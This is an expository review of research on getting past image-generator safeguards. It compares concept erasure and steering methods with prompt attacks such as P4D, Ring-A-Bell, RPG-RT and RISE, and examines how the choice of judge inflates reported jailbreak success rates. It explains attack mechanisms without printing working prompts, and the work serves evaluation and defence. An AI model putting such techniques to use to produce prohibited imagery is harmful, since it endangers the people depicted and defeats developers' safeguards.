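Few users of an image generator will train a language model to attack it. To see how ordinary people fare, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Moderator*, paid 32 participants from their own institutions, with an average age of about 22, to get round a safeguard of the same name, which changes the generator's weights instead of filtering prompts. Moderator trains a copy of the generator to draw more of the unwanted content, works out how the weights changed, and shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. The participants therefore had to find prompts that would still get the content from a model that had become bad at drawing it.

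Each participant received two of six possible targets and tried to produce them with both the original model and the altered one, in random order. They had 15 attempts per task and did not know the rule the safeguard enforced. The targets were harmless stand-ins, such as a cartoon character or a cat, so that participants would not be exposed to disturbing pictures. Participants earned $1 for taking part and another $1 for a successful evasion.

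Every volunteer quickly produced the targets with the original model. With the altered model, 65% still hadn't succeeded after 15 attempts, and the rest needed 8.3 times as many attempts as with the original. The 65% may be a share of tasks instead of people, because a chart in the paper labels it that way. Those who succeeded mostly described the target in detail without naming it, or asked for something closely related. Both methods are simple forms of the paraphrasing that language models automate.

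The limit of 15 attempts also matters. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 35% success rate after 15 attempts would mean about 2.8% per attempt and 76% after 50. The real figure at 50 would probably be lower, because the easiest targets and the most inventive people account for the early successes. Someone with a stronger motive than a dollar might also keep trying for longer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about casual attempts than about determined ones.

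Adversarial Nibbler invited the public to find prompts that looked harmless but made image generators produce unsafe pictures. A prompt filter has little to catch in such text, and the results from Li and colleagues mostly support this. The text classifier cut the success rate of these prompts from 28.3% to 19.4%, so about two-thirds of the successful prompts still worked. With the word list and gibberish check instead, the rate was 4.8%, which is surprising for prompts that are supposed to look innocent. This may be because the list contains words with many innocent uses. If so, it would also block many harmless requests, and a test on ordinary prompts would show whether it does.

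A safeguard may stop most people but fail against an automated search. Whether it should count as working depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. It spares users who never wanted an explicit picture and discourages those who try a few times out of curiosity. Success rates from DREAM or JANUS do not measure these benefits. The safeguard is much weaker protection where a single picture can do serious damage, as with a sexual image of a real person, because one persistent attacker is enough to produce it.

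The line between ordinary users and optimisers is also less firm than these experiments suggest. SneakyPrompt, PromptTune, DREAM and JANUS all have code online, and users can pass a successful prompt to people who lack the skill to produce one. Wang and colleagues tested Moderator on 200 prompts from SneakyPrompt, and it stopped most of them and did better than four filters. But SneakyPrompt belongs to the oldest generation of these attacks. A more demanding experiment would give paid volunteers fluent prompts from a newer program and let them adapt the wording.

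## Removing a concept from the model, and tests of whether it stays removed

A filter protects an open-weight model only while the person running the model leaves the filter on. The month Stable Diffusion was released, somebody posted a tutorial on removing its output filter "in 5 seconds". Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) report in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the image site Lexica returned pictures the filter would have withheld, apparently without restriction. Developers who publish weights have therefore tried to change what the model itself draws, so that people who download it get the protection without a separate filter.

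### Leaving pictures out of the training data

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data from which it had filtered explicit images. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time. They ran the same 4,703 prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0 and counted the pictures in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 and version 2.0 produced 417, so the filtering had removed a little under half.

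The prompts came from I2P. Schramowski and colleagues built this collection by searching Lexica for pictures matching 26 keywords for hate, violence, sexual content and similar themes, then taking the prompts that users had written for those pictures. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced an inappropriate picture 39% of the time. A search for offensive words would therefore have caught few of the prompts that led to such pictures.

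Some of what remained in version 2.0 probably came through gaps in the filtering. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, point out that training-data filters miss many offensive pictures. Stability AI had filtered the data for the image network but not for the text encoder, which was already trained. Retraining is also a slow and expensive way to respond to a problem found after release, and users complained that version 2.0 produced worse pictures.

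### Steering away from a concept during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method of Schramowski and colleagues, needs no retraining. It extends a technique called guidance, which most diffusion models already use. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε(z_t) + s · [ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t)]

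Here z_t is the half-finished picture, p is the prompt and s is the strength of the exaggeration. The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. SLD makes a third estimate, using a text S that lists twenty unwanted things such as violence, nudity and weapons, and subtracts the pull of that text:

ε_safe = ε(z_t) + s · [ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t) − μ · (ε(z_t, S) − ε(z_t))]

The program calculates a separate weight μ for each number in the picture's grid. This weight is zero wherever the prompt is not moving the picture towards the unwanted content, so a picture of a landscape should come out almost unchanged. In all but the strongest setting, the steering starts only after a few steps, when the composition is in place.

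On I2P, SLD reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 39% to 29% at the weakest of four settings and to 9% at the strongest. The classifier used to count them wrongly flags about 9% of harmless pictures, so its results can't show how many inappropriate ones were left. Quality did not seem to suffer, since people in a user study judged SLD's pictures at least as good as the originals about 63% of the time.

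SLD depends on the model knowing what the unwanted content looks like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such pictures from the training data. SLD also runs as extra code around the model, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out, just as they can leave out the output filter.

### Editing the weights

Gandikota and colleagues tried to make the steering permanent. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from the goal

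P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

where x is a picture, c is the concept to erase, P_old(x) is the probability that the original model draws x, and P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to that model, that x shows c. The exponent η sets the strength. With η = 1, if one picture is ten times as likely as another to show the concept, dividing by this term makes it ten times less likely to appear relative to the other.

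Nobody can compute these probabilities for a whole picture, but a diffusion model's noise estimates indicate how they change as the picture changes. This turns the goal into a target for training:

ε_new(x_t, c, t) ← ε_old(x_t, t) − η · [ε_old(x_t, c, t) − ε_old(x_t, t)]

The left side is the edited model's estimate of the noise in x_t, the half-finished picture at step t, when the prompt names the concept. The first term on the right is the original model's estimate with no prompt. The bracket is the change in that estimate when the prompt names the concept, so it represents what the original model has learned about the concept. Subtracting it moves the edited model's output away from the concept when the prompt names it. For example, if one number in the original model's estimate is 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with the concept, and η = 1, the edited model is trained to output 0.5 − (0.7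 − 0.5) = 0.3.

The method needs no collection of forbidden pictures. The edited model generates half-finished pictures from the concept's name, a frozen copy of the original model supplies the two estimates, and training updates the weights 1,000 times. Changing only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist and barely affects other styles. For nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers.

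The edited model produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, 83% fewer than the original. Erasing whole classes of object did more damage. Across ten models, each with one class erased, an image classifier's average recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its recognition of the other nine also fell, to 63.2%. The erasure of the French horn was nearly complete, but it cut recognition of the other objects to 49.4%. Erasing churches mostly removed the crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures. Raising η, which sets the strength of the erasure, from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

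Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, and that the weights were therefore "safe to distribute". Their evidence came from prompts that people had written for the original model, and nobody had yet searched for prompts that would defeat the edited one.

### Prompts that bring the concept back

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran such a search in *Prompting4Debugging*. Their white-box program, P4D, compares a safeguarded model with the original and looks for wording that makes the safeguarded model behave like the original. They started from I2P prompts that produced nudity in the original model but not in the safeguarded one. For ESD, there were 361 of these. They counted a prompt as a success if the nudity detector flagged at least one of three pictures.

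P4D succeeded with 66.6% of the prompts against ESD and 52.7% against SLD's strongest setting. The safeguard had previously stopped all of the prompts counted, so these percentages do not estimate how often it fails on sexual requests in general. They also combine results from two versions of the search, so each prompt had two chances to succeed.

As a control, Chin and colleagues inserted random words into the prompts without any search, and 14.1% succeeded against ESD and 22.9% against SLD's strongest setting. Many of the prompts had evidently already been close to getting past the safeguards. One version of P4D succeeded slightly less often against SLD (25.7%) than shuffling the words did (27.7%). The researchers then found that SLD had hindered the search more than it had blocked the images, and adjusting the search raised that version's success rate to 41.0%.

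*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs much less access to the target model. Ring-A-Bell identifies how a general text encoder represents a concept in its embeddings, then searches for wording that carries the concept, without using the target model. The team generated one image from each of 95 I2P prompts associated with nudity, then repeated the test with the rewritten prompts. The table compares their results with those of P4D. A negative prompt is a simpler form of steering, in which the program replaces the unprompted estimate with one based on a description of what to avoid.

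| Safeguard | P4D: random words added | P4D: two searches combined | Ring-A-Bell: original prompts | Ring-A-Bell: rewritten once | Ring-A-Bell: best of three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| ESD | 14.1% | 66.6% | 12.6% | 35.8% | 55.8% |
| SLD, strongest setting | 22.9% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| SLD, second strongest | 23.1% | 55.3% | 12.6% | 61.1% | 86.3% |
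| Negative prompt | 18.2% | 41.0% | 4.2% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

SLD's strongest setting looks six times as good as ESD on the original prompts, but slightly worse after one rewrite of the prompts. A developer who compared them only on the original prompts would have learned little about which one better resists an attacker.

Hsu and colleagues also added Stable Diffusion's output filter behind each safeguard. With one rewrite per prompt, the filter cut the nudity rate for ESD from 35.8% to 9.5%. For 250 prompts associated with violence, it cut the rate only from 54.0% to 49.2%, as expected from a filter whose 17 concepts are all sexual. An external filter can therefore add substantial protection to an edited model if it covers the subject and nobody has removed it.

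Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, also recovered removed concepts, using a white-box attack called UnlearnDiffAtk. A diffusion model removes noise from a picture most accurately when the prompt describes the picture, so its errors can show which of several prompts fits best. UnlearnDiffAtk uses the edited model's own errors to guide its search for a prompt, so it doesn't need a copy of the original model. It adds only three to five tokens (words or pieces of words) to a prompt. The attack brought back nudity, painting styles and objects in models edited to remove them, including ESD, one of the strongest tested.

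### A broken link or a lost ability?

When a prompt makes an edited model produce a removed concept, the model may have retained the concept, or the attack may have reintroduced it. Pham and colleagues had to address this question because their attack uses example pictures. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a new embedding, in effect an invented word, that makes the model generate what the pictures show.

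One test covered seven erasure and steering methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using an invented word in place of the erased concept's ordinary name. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 9.9% of pictures when the prompt used the ordinary name and 57.9% when it used the invented word. The rate for the unedited model was 77.9%. For ESD, one of the seven methods, the invented word raised the rate from 0.2% to 60.1%. For painting styles, 50 participants compared generated pictures with the artist's real works and rated the recovered styles as closer to the artist's than pictures from the unedited model.

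To check whether an invented word can teach a model something new, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits and withheld one digit from the second. Invented words worked much worse for the missing digit. They also worked worse on Stable Diffusion for subjects probably absent from its training data. These results support the conclusion that the concepts had survived erasure, though they don't rule out that the invented words contributed something.

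UnlearnDiffAtk is less able to supply the removed concept itself. It chooses five tokens from the vocabulary of about 49,000 in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, and that choice carries at most 78 bits, about as much as ten typed characters. That is far too little to describe what a naked body or a Van Gogh looks like, so the model must have supplied the rest.

The four studies suggest that erasure often breaks the link between a word and a concept but leaves the model able to draw the concept. Pham and colleagues compare it to filtering the input. ESD's training target helps explain why the ability remains. It defines what the edited model should do when the prompt is c, but not what it should do with the many other inputs that might produce the same picture. Training also affects related wording, because its embeddings are close, but it doesn't include a search for distant wording that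 still works.

The invented word did not always bring back the removed concept. With a method called Forget-Me-Not, it recovered parachutes in 93.4% of pictures but no churches or English springer spaniels. Those two concepts may have been removed, or the search may have missed them. Even so, Forget-Me-Not was not a strong safeguard, since Hsu and colleagues got nudity from it with 37.9% of their unaltered prompts.

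The digit experiment also bears on data filtering, which aims to prevent the ability from forming. If it never formed, an attacker who can only change the input has much less to recover. Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows how hard this is for a subject as common on the web as nudity. Filtering may be more practical for a rare subject that a developer can find and remove almost completely.

### Defences built with attacks in mind

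Developers have responded by using attacks to design or test new safeguards. Some methods, such as RACE and AdvUnlearn, include attacks in training. A program searches for inputs that recover the removed concept, and the model learns to resist those too. Other methods leave the model unchanged and act on the prompt instead.

SteerDiff, which Zhang, He and Chen (2024), in *SteerDiff*, tested against several attacks, belongs to the latter group. A small classifier slides along the prompt's embeddings, looking for unsafe words and phrases. When it finds one, SteerDiff replaces the embedding e with

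e_steered = a · W · e + (1 − a) · e

where W is a table of numbers learned from pairs of unsafe and safe phrases, such as "killed" and "saved", and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the meaning shifts.

In their tests, SteerDiff stopped more attack prompts than the older methods, but more than a quarter of the prompts from each attack still worked. With P4D's nudity prompts, 25.36% succeeded against SteerDiff, compared with 37.25% against SLD's strongest setting, 55.40% against ESD and 95.21% against unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ring-A-Bell's success rate was 27.85% against SteerDiff and 52.80% against ESD, while MMA-Diffusion's was 28.80% against SteerDiff and 87.30% against ESD.

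The test was also easier than it may look, because the attack prompts appear to have come from ready-made collections of prompts that other people found against other safeguards. A program that searched against SteerDiff itself could look for wording its classifier does not recognise, much as fluent paraphrases get past ordinary text classifiers. SteerDiff also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it, which is the problem erasure was meant to solve.

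Zhang, He and Chen include RACE and AdvUnlearn only in a comparison on ordinary I2P prompts about sexual content. RACE had the lowest rate of inappropriate pictures, 10.22%, followed by SteerDiff with 16.33%, while AdvUnlearn had 21.13% and the unprotected model 46.29%. ESD had the highest rate of the safeguards, 37.52%, which is only 19% below the unprotected model, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had measured a drop of 83%. Gandikota and colleagues counted exposed body parts across all of I2P, whereas Zhang, He and Chen used only the sexual prompts and added a second classifier that flags a much wider range of content. Even within the SteerDiff paper, SteerDiff's rate on sexual prompts is 16.33% in one comparison and 6.89% in another. Small differences between methods in this literature are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another.

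### Damage to neighbours, and further training

Damage to other concepts remains an active research problem, as the title of *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) shows. Another new erasure method, *TILDE* (2026), appeared in the same month. Gandikota and Pham, whose early papers reached opposite conclusions about ESD, later worked together on *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025).

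The published rates are limited evidence about current generators because the test models are old. ESD, SLD, SteerDiff and most of the attacks on them used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model with a small text encoder. A current model such as Qwen-Image-2.0 has a larger encoder, which might make erasure more thorough, if one edit affects more ways of expressing the same idea, or might give an attacker more ways to produce the concept.

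A more basic limit on any safeguard in an open-weight model is that users can train the model further. Pham and colleagues called retraining on example pictures a "trivial" way to restore an erased concept and excluded it from their experiments for that reason, so they did not measure how much training it takes. But ESD needs only 1,000 small adjustments to remove a concept, and there is no obvious reason why restoring it should take vastly more. Filtering the training data offers no lasting protection either, because a model can learn from new pictures what the developer left out.

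The person doing the training need not intend any harm. People routinely adapt open-weight models to a style or a subject and share the results on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, and each adaptation may shift the weights that erasure had changed. *TILDE* cites one paper on the "unstable nature" of unlearning in image generators and another on preventing models from relearning what was removed. Testing an edited model on the day of its release cannot show whether the concept will stay removed. It would be more useful to train the model further, on harmless pictures as well as prohibited ones, and then measure how often the concept returns.

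### From open models to hosted services

White-box tests can show that a concept is still in a model. If a company offers that model through a website, the model's safety depends on the filters, refusals and account monitoring around it. The tests also indicate what would happen if the weights leaked.

These tests cannot measure how often the service fails. A customer who can only type text cannot submit the invented embeddings of Pham and colleagues. A customer can type a P4D prompt, but the service may filter it, rewrite it, process it with an unfamiliar text encoder and then filter the resulting image. Hsu and colleagues found that Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and the video service Gen-2 blocked nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts until someone edited them by hand.

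Some attacks carry over to other image generators. Chin and colleagues took nudity prompts that had defeated all four of their open safeguarded models and tried them on other systems. The prompts succeeded 56.14% of the time on SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL-E 3. SDXL's rate is probably high partly because the model is similar to the original target. The Midjourney result shows that a prompt can work on a system whose internals the attacker has never seen.

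The 8.77% figure for DALL-E 3 overstates the risk from an ordinary request, because these were the most effective prompts from a long search. Nobody had optimised them against DALL-E 3, so the figure may also understate the risk from a determined attacker. Xie and colleagues got prohibited images from DALL-E 3 far more often with a prompt rewriter they had trained.

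## Outside tests of commercial image generators

Published success rates for attacks on DALL-E 3 range from 0% to over 85%, partly because the attacks differ in strength and partly because teams measured success differently. Outside testers cannot see a service's filters, which may change overnight, but they choose the prompts, the number of tries and how to judge the results. Each of these choices can change the rate severalfold.

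### High claims and their denominators

The highest figure for DALL-E 3 comes from a method called FGPI. In *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to examine a prompt and the resulting picture, suggest how to make the attack more effective, and rewrite the prompt. They used more than 6,000 example conversations covering seven types of attack, and report success rates above 90% within five rounds. Kharlapenko and colleagues at the AI security company White Circle quote FGPI's rate on DALL-E 3 as 85.71%, which could be six successes in seven attempts or 60 in 70. If there were only seven attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 97%, much wider than for 70.

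Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, designed a method called RPG-RT for services whose defences the attacker does not know. A language model writes several versions of a prompt and sends them all to the service. The service may reject a version, return a picture that a detector classifies as safe, or return one that the detector classifies as explicit. RPG-RT ranks an explicit picture above the other two results. It does not rank a safe picture above a rejection, because a rejection suggests that the request came close to the prohibited content. Between two pictures with the same verdict, it prefers the one with the higher score,

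score = h + c · s

where h measures how harmful the picture is, s measures how closely the rest of it resembles what the original prompt would produce on an unprotected model, and c sets the balance. The language model trains on these preferences and then tries again.

RPG-RT's published success rate on DALL-E 3 is 31.33%. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, that test used ten hand-picked prompts that are not public. If each prompt were scored as a single success or failure, the rate would be a multiple of 10%, so it is probably the share of pictures that succeeded. With 30 pictures per prompt, for instance, 94 successes out of 300 would give 31.33%. Ten prompts is still a very small sample, because one unusually effective prompt can supply a large share of the successful pictures.

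*GenBreak*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, describes a program that writes prompts and trains on a stand-in model before it attacks commercial ones. Training rewards both evading filters and producing severe images, because earlier methods tended to achieve only one of the two. PaperNotes' online summary of the paper reports a 70% success rate for nudity on the image service Leonardo.ai with a single attempt.

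People can also write such prompts by hand, without a search program, as Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) did in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*. They sorted their prompts into five groups by how each disguised the content, for example as art or as teaching material. They report a success rate of up to 74.47% in their abstract, but that figure comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model. It is the rate for the most successful disguise, as scored by whichever of three judges gave the highest rate, and it counts a prompt as successful if one of four pictures got through. With one picture per prompt, the rate for that disguise is 54.95% according to the same judge and 43.71% according to another.

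The success rates on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen ranged from 49.33% to 74.00%, with 150 attempts for each disguise. Four of these 20 rates are impossible with 150 attempts. A rate of 63.00%, for example, would need 94.5 successes. The researchers may have averaged two counts or made more attempts than they state. A bigger problem is that Mustafa and colleagues judged the images using existing image classifiers and "qualitative inspection", so some of their successes may be pictures that look like art or teaching material and that the service's rules allow.

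### Prompts, interfaces and refusals

The wording of test prompts can change the result completely, so a company and its critics could truthfully report very different success rates for the same image generator. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* (2026) describes a test with 240 prompts about 36 public figures, each asking for a scene such as a leader holding an extremist symbol. The researchers used three versions of OpenAI's chat model with the same image generator. None of the prompts succeeded in plain English. When the researchers described the people and symbols indirectly, in a deliberately chosen mix of languages, success rates rose to 68%, 76% and 86% across the three versions. Mixing languages at random gave less than 32%.

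The same model may also behave differently in an app and in the interface that developers use. *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) describes an audit of 16 generators by AI or Not, a company that sells detection of AI-generated content. ChatGPT and Recraft refused to make identity documents showing minors in their consumer apps but made them through the developer interface, so testing only the apps would have missed the problem. The headline rate of 92%, or 69 of 75 attempts, is less informative because it counts any document "of some quality". Only five of the generators produced documents that could deceive a human reviewer.

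A generator's failure rate depends on whether refused requests are counted. Alice, another company that sells AI safety services, tested 14 image generators on 1,510 adversarial prompts. It reports that half of all outputs were unsafe and that high refusal rates hid unsafe images. If a system refuses 80 of 100 requests and ten of the 20 pictures it produces are unsafe, its failure rate is 10% of requests but 50% of pictures. The rate per request is more useful for estimating how many requests an attacker needs, and the rate per picture for judging the safeguards that act after a request has been accepted.

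Researchers have trouble telling whether newer models are safer. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which covers seven models, attributes this partly to "fragmented evaluation practices".

### How a judge changes the count

Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how much judges distort these rates. They collected human labels for about 1,300 pictures, mostly from commercial services. Annotators sorted each picture into no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as successes. The team then calibrated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge against human verdicts. They wrote a strict definition of each kind of violation, revised the definitions after seeing the model's mistakes in small trial runs, and froze them before the main comparisons.

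A judge's precision and recall determine how far its count differs from the human one:

pictures flagged = explicit pictures × recall / precision

People labelled 53 of the 189 pictures in the DALL-E 3 nudity set as explicit. The table shows the formula applied to five judges. The first four appear in earlier attack studies.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pictures flagged | Apparent success rate |
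|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 6 | 3% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 | 0.11 | 24 | 13% |
| Q16-CLIP | 0.27 | 0.57 | 111 | 59% |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 120 | 63% |
| Gemini with strict definition | 0.67 | 0.70 | 55 | 29% |
| People | – | – | 53 | 28% |

The success rate for the same pictures is 3% or 63%, depending on the judge. The team deliberately included many suspicious pictures, so none of these figures is DALL-E 3's actual failure rate. Gemini's total is nearly right partly by luck, because it wrongly flagged about 18 pictures and missed 16, and these errors nearly cancel out. Its recall may also be overstated, because the team chose extra pictures with high Gemini scores, which leaves fewer of the violations that Gemini scored low.

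Judges' errors also vary from one service to another. NudeNet, the detector that Cao and colleagues used for nudity, found 55% of the explicit pictures from Leonardo.ai, 24% of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 5% of those from Google's Nano Banana 2. A comparison of these services that relied on NudeNet would partly measure NudeNet. (The paper's text puts this detector's recall on well-defended services at 4–8%, but its own table shows 5–24%.)

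The problem gets worse when an attack program is trained on the judge's scores. The program is rewarded equally for pictures that break the rule and pictures the judge wrongly scores as breaking it. Researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking. A judge can therefore be fairly precise on an ordinary sample and badly wrong about pictures from a program trained on its scores. Kharlapenko and colleagues found an extreme case in an earlier method called curiosity-driven red-teaming. When trained in its original style, the method had a success rate of 100.0% according to the classifier and 0.0% according to Gemini.

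### Earlier attacks, run again

Xu and colleagues give a web address for FGPI's code and data, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found nothing usable there, so they built their own version from the method's description. They ran it on their own computers against FLUX.2, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, behind OpenAI's moderation classifier at a permissive threshold. The test used 75 prompts with five rewrites each.

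A judge like the one in the original paper rated 55 of the 75 prompts (73.3%) as successful, but Gemini's calibrated verdict counted only 5 (6.7%). At least 50 of the 55 apparent successes therefore failed the stricter test. Only 2.9% of the pictures counted as violations, which would be 11 of 375. Gemini makes mistakes too, but if it missed 30% of the successful prompts, the true number would still be only about seven.

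The team had working code for RPG-RT. Against the steering safeguard SLD on an open-weight model, its success rate was 75%, close to the published 77%. On DALL-E 3, NudeNet classified 17 of 33 prompts (52%) as successes, while Gemini accepted 3 of 990 pictures (0.3%). These percentages exaggerate the difference because the first counts prompts and the second counts pictures. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so the success rate per prompt under Gemini was at most 9%. Training RPG-RT on Gemini's verdicts raised the share of successful pictures to 1.7%. Its successful prompts mostly recombined pieces of the human-written prompts it started from, and it found no successful prompts when the team started it with simpler ones.

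Lenient judging cannot explain every drop in success rates. SneakyPrompt and two other rewording methods, PGJ and MACPrompt, succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on open-weight models, within a few percentage points of their published rates. On DALL-E 3, all three scored 0% by both their own judges and human review, so the prompts failed against the service itself. Gemini judged 0.8% of DREAM's ready-made prompts successful on DALL-E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. The team's version of JANUS found no successful prompts on DALL-E 3.

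In an experiment with FLUX.2, curiosity-driven red-teaming and the FGPI version, both trained on Gemini's verdicts, produced violations in 13.0% and 8.3% of pictures with the moderation classifier at its permissive threshold. Both rates fell to 0% when the team tightened the threshold and changed nothing else. Training against the strict filter did not help, because these programs learn from successes and had almost none. While collecting training data for FGPI, the team found 51 violating pictures in 1,444 requests at the permissive threshold, but only 3 in 1,550 at the strict one. A high rate on an open-weight model with a weak filter is therefore poor evidence of how vulnerable a well-defended service is.

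Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that faulty judges, reward hacking and good starting prompts account for most of the high rates on well-defended services. Their evidence is strong for RPG-RT but weaker for FGPI's 85.71%, because they report FGPI results only on FLUX.2 and their reconstruction may lack whatever made the original work. They did not test the prompt rewriter that Xie and colleagues used to raise the chance of a prohibited picture on DALL-E 3 to over 50%. OpenAI may also have strengthened DALL-E 3's safeguards between the original tests and the new ones, which would lower the rates without making the old figures wrong. According to a note added to Promptfoo's *Automated Jailbreaking Techniques with DALL-E* (2024), OpenAI retired DALL-E 3 on May 12, 2026, so the original tests can no longer be repeated on its service.

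### A search for strategies

The team's own method, RISE, searches for strategies instead of single prompts. A strategy is a set of instructions for writing many different prompts, which RISE gives to a public language model that rarely refuses requests. RISE sends the resulting prompts to the service, has Gemini score the pictures, and varies the strategies that produced the highest-scoring ones. In a test on FLUX.2, running the same kind of search on single prompts cut the success rate from 3.67% to 0.9%. Kharlapenko and colleagues have not published the strategies or the successful prompts.

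For most services, the team used 2,500 requests on the search and another 1,500 on the five best strategies. They generated three pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one showed a violation. The table gives the rates for nudity.

| Service | During the search, confirmed by people | Five best strategies, Gemini's count | Five best strategies, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
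| DALL-E 3 | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | – | – |

People confirmed only about 55% of the prompts that Gemini, even after calibration, had counted as successes on DALL-E 3. Leonardo.ai was far easier to attack than the other services, so GenBreak's 70% success rate there does not imply a high rate on GPT-Image-2.

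The five strategies were the best found in a long search, so their success rates overstate the risk from an ordinary request. The rates are also based on few successes. At three pictures per prompt, 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts, so the rate for GPT-Image-2 reflects about 16 successful prompts. Sampling error alone would put the true rate between roughly 2% and 5%, and the uncertainty is larger still because prompts from the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together.

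RISE's lead over earlier methods is smaller than the headline comparison of 13% with "near zero" suggests. The 13.33% is a rate per prompt, with three tries each, while RPG-RT's rates are per picture. Measured per picture with Gemini as the judge, RISE's rate on DALL-E 3 is at least 3.9% during the search and at least 8.1% with its best strategies, compared with 1.7% for RPG-RT after training on Gemini's verdicts. RISE's rate is still at least twice RPG-RT's, and nearly five times as high with its best strategies.

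The team also tested four other kinds of content. For these, they multiplied Gemini's success rate by its precision on a labelled sample instead of checking every picture by hand. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, for example, Gemini's rate was 54.9% and its precision was 0.38, which gives an adjusted rate of 20.9%. The table shows Gemini's rate first and the adjusted rate second.

| Content | DALL-E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
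|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or dehumanising | 69.9% → 32.9% | 33.6% → 21.3% | 51.7% → 31.0% |
| Graphic violence | 10.1% → 5.4% | 54.9% → 20.9% | 38.1% → 19.1% |
| Self-injury | 1.8% → 0.9% | 50.5% → 47.0% | 14.3% → 11.2% |
| Suicide | 21.4% → 10.1% | 15.0% → 9.0% | 12.3% → 7.4% |

Most of these rates are higher than those for nudity, but less certain. For hateful pictures on GPT-Image-2, the precision comes from one person's labels for 30 pictures, and because of that small sample alone, the adjusted rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 39%. The adjustment also removes false alarms without adding the violations that Gemini missed, which on DALL-E 3 included 63% of the suicide pictures. Only the 0.9% for self-injury on DALL-E 3 comes from a full human check.

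No service is safest in every category. Of the three services, DALL-E 3 had the highest rate for nudity but the lowest for violence and self-injury. The attack may explain part of this pattern, because the team switched to a different prompt-writing model for violence and self-injury on DALL-E 3 after the usual one produced too few violations. A single overall score would hide these differences and depend heavily on which categories the tester included.

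### How far to trust the labels

Members of the research team produced all the human labels, working with minimal guidance. They agreed only moderately on nudity (0.46–0.57 out of 1) and less on the other categories, from 0.24 for hateful pictures to 0.38 for self-injury. A different group of annotators could therefore produce noticeably different success rates, especially for hate.

White Circle also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI security and benefits when safeguards look weak. But the main correction in its paper lowers the failure rates that others had published, so the paper does not simply exaggerate the danger. The correction also makes the company's own method look better by comparison.

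Kharlapenko and colleagues checked whether their definition of nudity worked only with Gemini. They gave 582 labelled pictures to other vision-language models, and six agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of them. This makes it less likely that RISE merely learned to exploit errors particular to Gemini. It does not test the human labels, which would require annotators with no stake in the result. Models can also refuse to judge such pictures, as GPT-4.1 did for 242 of the 582.

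### Newer models, higher rates

Google and OpenAI released new image models after the original tests, and White Circle ran RISE on those too. According to EURweb, which cites the news site Startup Fortune, the attack succeeded in 20.7% of attempts on Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5% on Nano Banana 2. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare was 7.8%, compared with 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. A success again meant that at least one of three pictures broke the nudity rules.

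These increases are probably too large to come from chance variation between searches. When Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated their search on FLUX.2, the highest rate (5.57%) was about 1.5 times the lowest (3.67%), whereas the new models' rates are 2.2 and 2.4 times those of their predecessors. But EURweb does not report the number of prompts, or whether White Circle ran a fresh search against each new model or reused strategies that had worked on the old one. A team that improves its attack between tests can get a higher rate even if the safeguards are just as strong.

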